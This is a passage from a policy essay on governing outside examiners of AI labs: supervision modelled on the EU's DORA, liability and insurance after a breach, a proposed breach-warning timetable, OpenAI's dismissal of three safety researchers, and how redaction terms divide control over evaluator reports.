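Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let financial supervisors oversee technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. The supervisors choose these companies partly by how hard they would be to replace and how many important institutions use them. In November 2025 the supervisors named the first 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

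Supervisors can demand documents from these companies and inspect their premises. A company that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a supplier ignores security recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it.

Before a bank signs a contract for an important service, DORA also requires it to consider whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier. The bank must report a major incident to its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second.

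A similar law for AI could place an examiner under direct supervision once it served several labs or held particularly sensitive material. The supervisor could inspect the examiner's defences without reading the labs' files, to avoid creating another place to steal them from.

DORA is an imperfect model, however. Its main purpose is to keep services running, and a lab can't recover from the theft of a secret the way a bank can recover from an outage. It also leaves out audit firms, the closest equivalent to an AI examiner. Lawmakers instead told the Commission to review by January 2026 whether auditors needed stricter rules.

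### Who pays after a breach?

Advisers' contracts often limit what a client can claim, sometimes to a multiple of the fee. German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million per audit for ordinary negligence. Such caps keep auditors in business, but clients bear any loss above the cap.

Labs rarely publish their contracts with examiners. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract extracts that require an assessor to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information. Under one extract, this duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the assessor must protect for as long as they remain secret. The extracts contain no clause on liability, insurance or breach notification, though the full agreements may.

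Removing the liability cap wouldn't help much. Suppose an examiner with $15 million in assets and $10 million of insurance loses secrets worth $1 billion. The labs could recover at most $25 million, or 2.5% of their loss, and the examiner would close. Unlimited liability might also discourage small nonprofits from examining labs at all.

A moderate amount of liability could still improve security. In the earlier security spending example, raising the body's share of the loss from 4% to 25% would raise its spending from $1 million to $4 million and cut everyone's remaining expected loss from $50 million to $20 million. A nonprofit would need the labs or a government to help pay for this, since its fees and donations might not cover it.

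Cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, lawyers and some claims from clients, up to a limit. It seldom covers the market value of a stolen trade secret, which is very hard to establish. Policies also exclude some attacks by states. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has told its members to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Quietly copying an examiner's files probably wouldn't meet that test, but an insurer might use a broader exclusion to dispute the claim. Merck, an American drug maker, fought its insurers for years over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. An insurer may be more useful before a breach, if it refuses to cover an examiner that hasn't fixed obvious weaknesses.

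A lab would also have trouble getting compensation from a public body. The American government allows some negligence lawsuits against itself, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement, and an agency could argue that how much it spent on security was such a decision. An official who leaks trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year, but the law that makes this a crime gives the lab no right to sue.

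After the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government and a contractor agreed in 2022 to pay $63 million, less than $3 for each person whose background records the intruders took. Only people who had lost money could claim. They sued under a privacy law that protects individuals, so a company couldn't have used it. EU institutions must pay for damage they cause, but a claimant generally has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the claimant.

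The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A lab could probably still sue a verifier for losing its files. But if a criminal attacked the public using weights stolen from a verifier, the victims might have no claim against the verifier.

Even full compensation couldn't restore a secret. A court can order a thief to stop using a stolen method, but a foreign developer may be beyond its reach, and the lab would have to prove that the developer had used the method. Once a secret becomes public, trade-secret law no longer protects it. Compensating a lab for stolen weights also wouldn't protect the public from criminals, who could run a dangerous model without safeguards.

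### A breach rule agreed in advance

An early warning can prevent losses that compensation can't repair, so the labs and their examiner should agree on the rules before any files move. Without a common rule, each may have its own reason to delay, and Irregular's warning to OpenAI came at least eight weeks after the incidents. A workable rule could look like this:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
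| Within 24 hours of a credible sign of a breach | The examiner warns every lab whose material the intruder could have reached. It stops file transfers and closes any account that may be compromised |
| Within 72 hours | An investigator chosen in advance secures the logs. The examiner gives each lab a list of the files the intruder could have opened |
| Within 30 days | The investigator gives all the labs the same account of the cause and publishes a summary |
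| After the repairs | The investigator confirms that transfers can resume. A lab that still refuses must give its reasons publicly |

The 24-hour period for warning labs should start before the examiner knows whose files are affected, unlike the 72-hour period that the American bank regulators promised. Some early warnings will be false alarms, which labs would have to accept. Police might want to delay publication while they watch an intruder, but the examiner should still warn the labs privately. If investigators suspect a lab, they could withhold from it the details that would help it hide evidence.

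The examiner would have an interest in minimising the breach, and a lab under examination might want to exaggerate it, so the investigator should be a firm that all the labs have accepted. The labs should pay the firm through a common fund. Evaluators could keep working on site during the investigation, unless the intruder had taken over one of their accounts at the lab.

Each contract should also expressly permit a joint warning about a breach. The OpenAI extracts treat even the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an examiner with five such contracts might worry that telling one lab about a breach would reveal something about another.

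### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules also bind lab employees who explain their company's systems to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

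OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary sympathetic to the researchers, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found a more serious breach of trust than the researchers had described, but it gave no details. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

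The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

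In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that OpenAI was still developing its rules for outside investigators while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

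The published evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't released its investigation, and the researchers can describe only what OpenAI told them. Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break rules that their employer never made clear.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, which counts against that fear, though the work is narrower than METR had proposed. Nobody has published evidence on whether OpenAI's remaining staff now speak less freely to evaluators.

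A lab can reduce the danger by putting in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator. Anthropic's rule lets employees talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about a few listed subjects. This is easier to follow than rules that change during an investigation. If a lab accuses an employee of breaking the rules, an independent person should be able to see the evidence and hear the employee's side.

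California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator. A researcher could therefore have less protection when speaking to METR than to the state attorney general, even if METR was better able to judge the danger. A law that requires outside examination should also protect honest disclosures to the examiner.

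### How redaction terms divide control

Redaction terms determine how much of an examiner's work the public can read. Under the contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025, an assessor needs the company's written approval before publishing anything. The extracts also treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, so an assessor would need permission to publish its own test results before the model's release.

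OpenAI's terms have since become less restrictive. Its September 2026 principles give labs time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Delaying publication is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that an attacker could use, but harder to justify when it finds that managers ignored a warning.

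Evaluators may also soften a report without any veto. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their choices were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

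The FRONTIER Act offers a better way to settle disputes over redactions. A developer could remove information from the public version of a verifier's report only to protect specified interests, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. The verifier would send the full report directly to the Commerce Department. If federal or state attorneys general thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the department to review it within 30 days.

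The bill doesn't give the verifier a right to ask for that review, although the verifier would know best what the redaction had hidden. Labs and examiners could include such a right in their contracts now and name an independent reviewer. The reviewer could read the disputed passage at the lab without keeping a copy, so settling the dispute wouldn't create another archive to protect.
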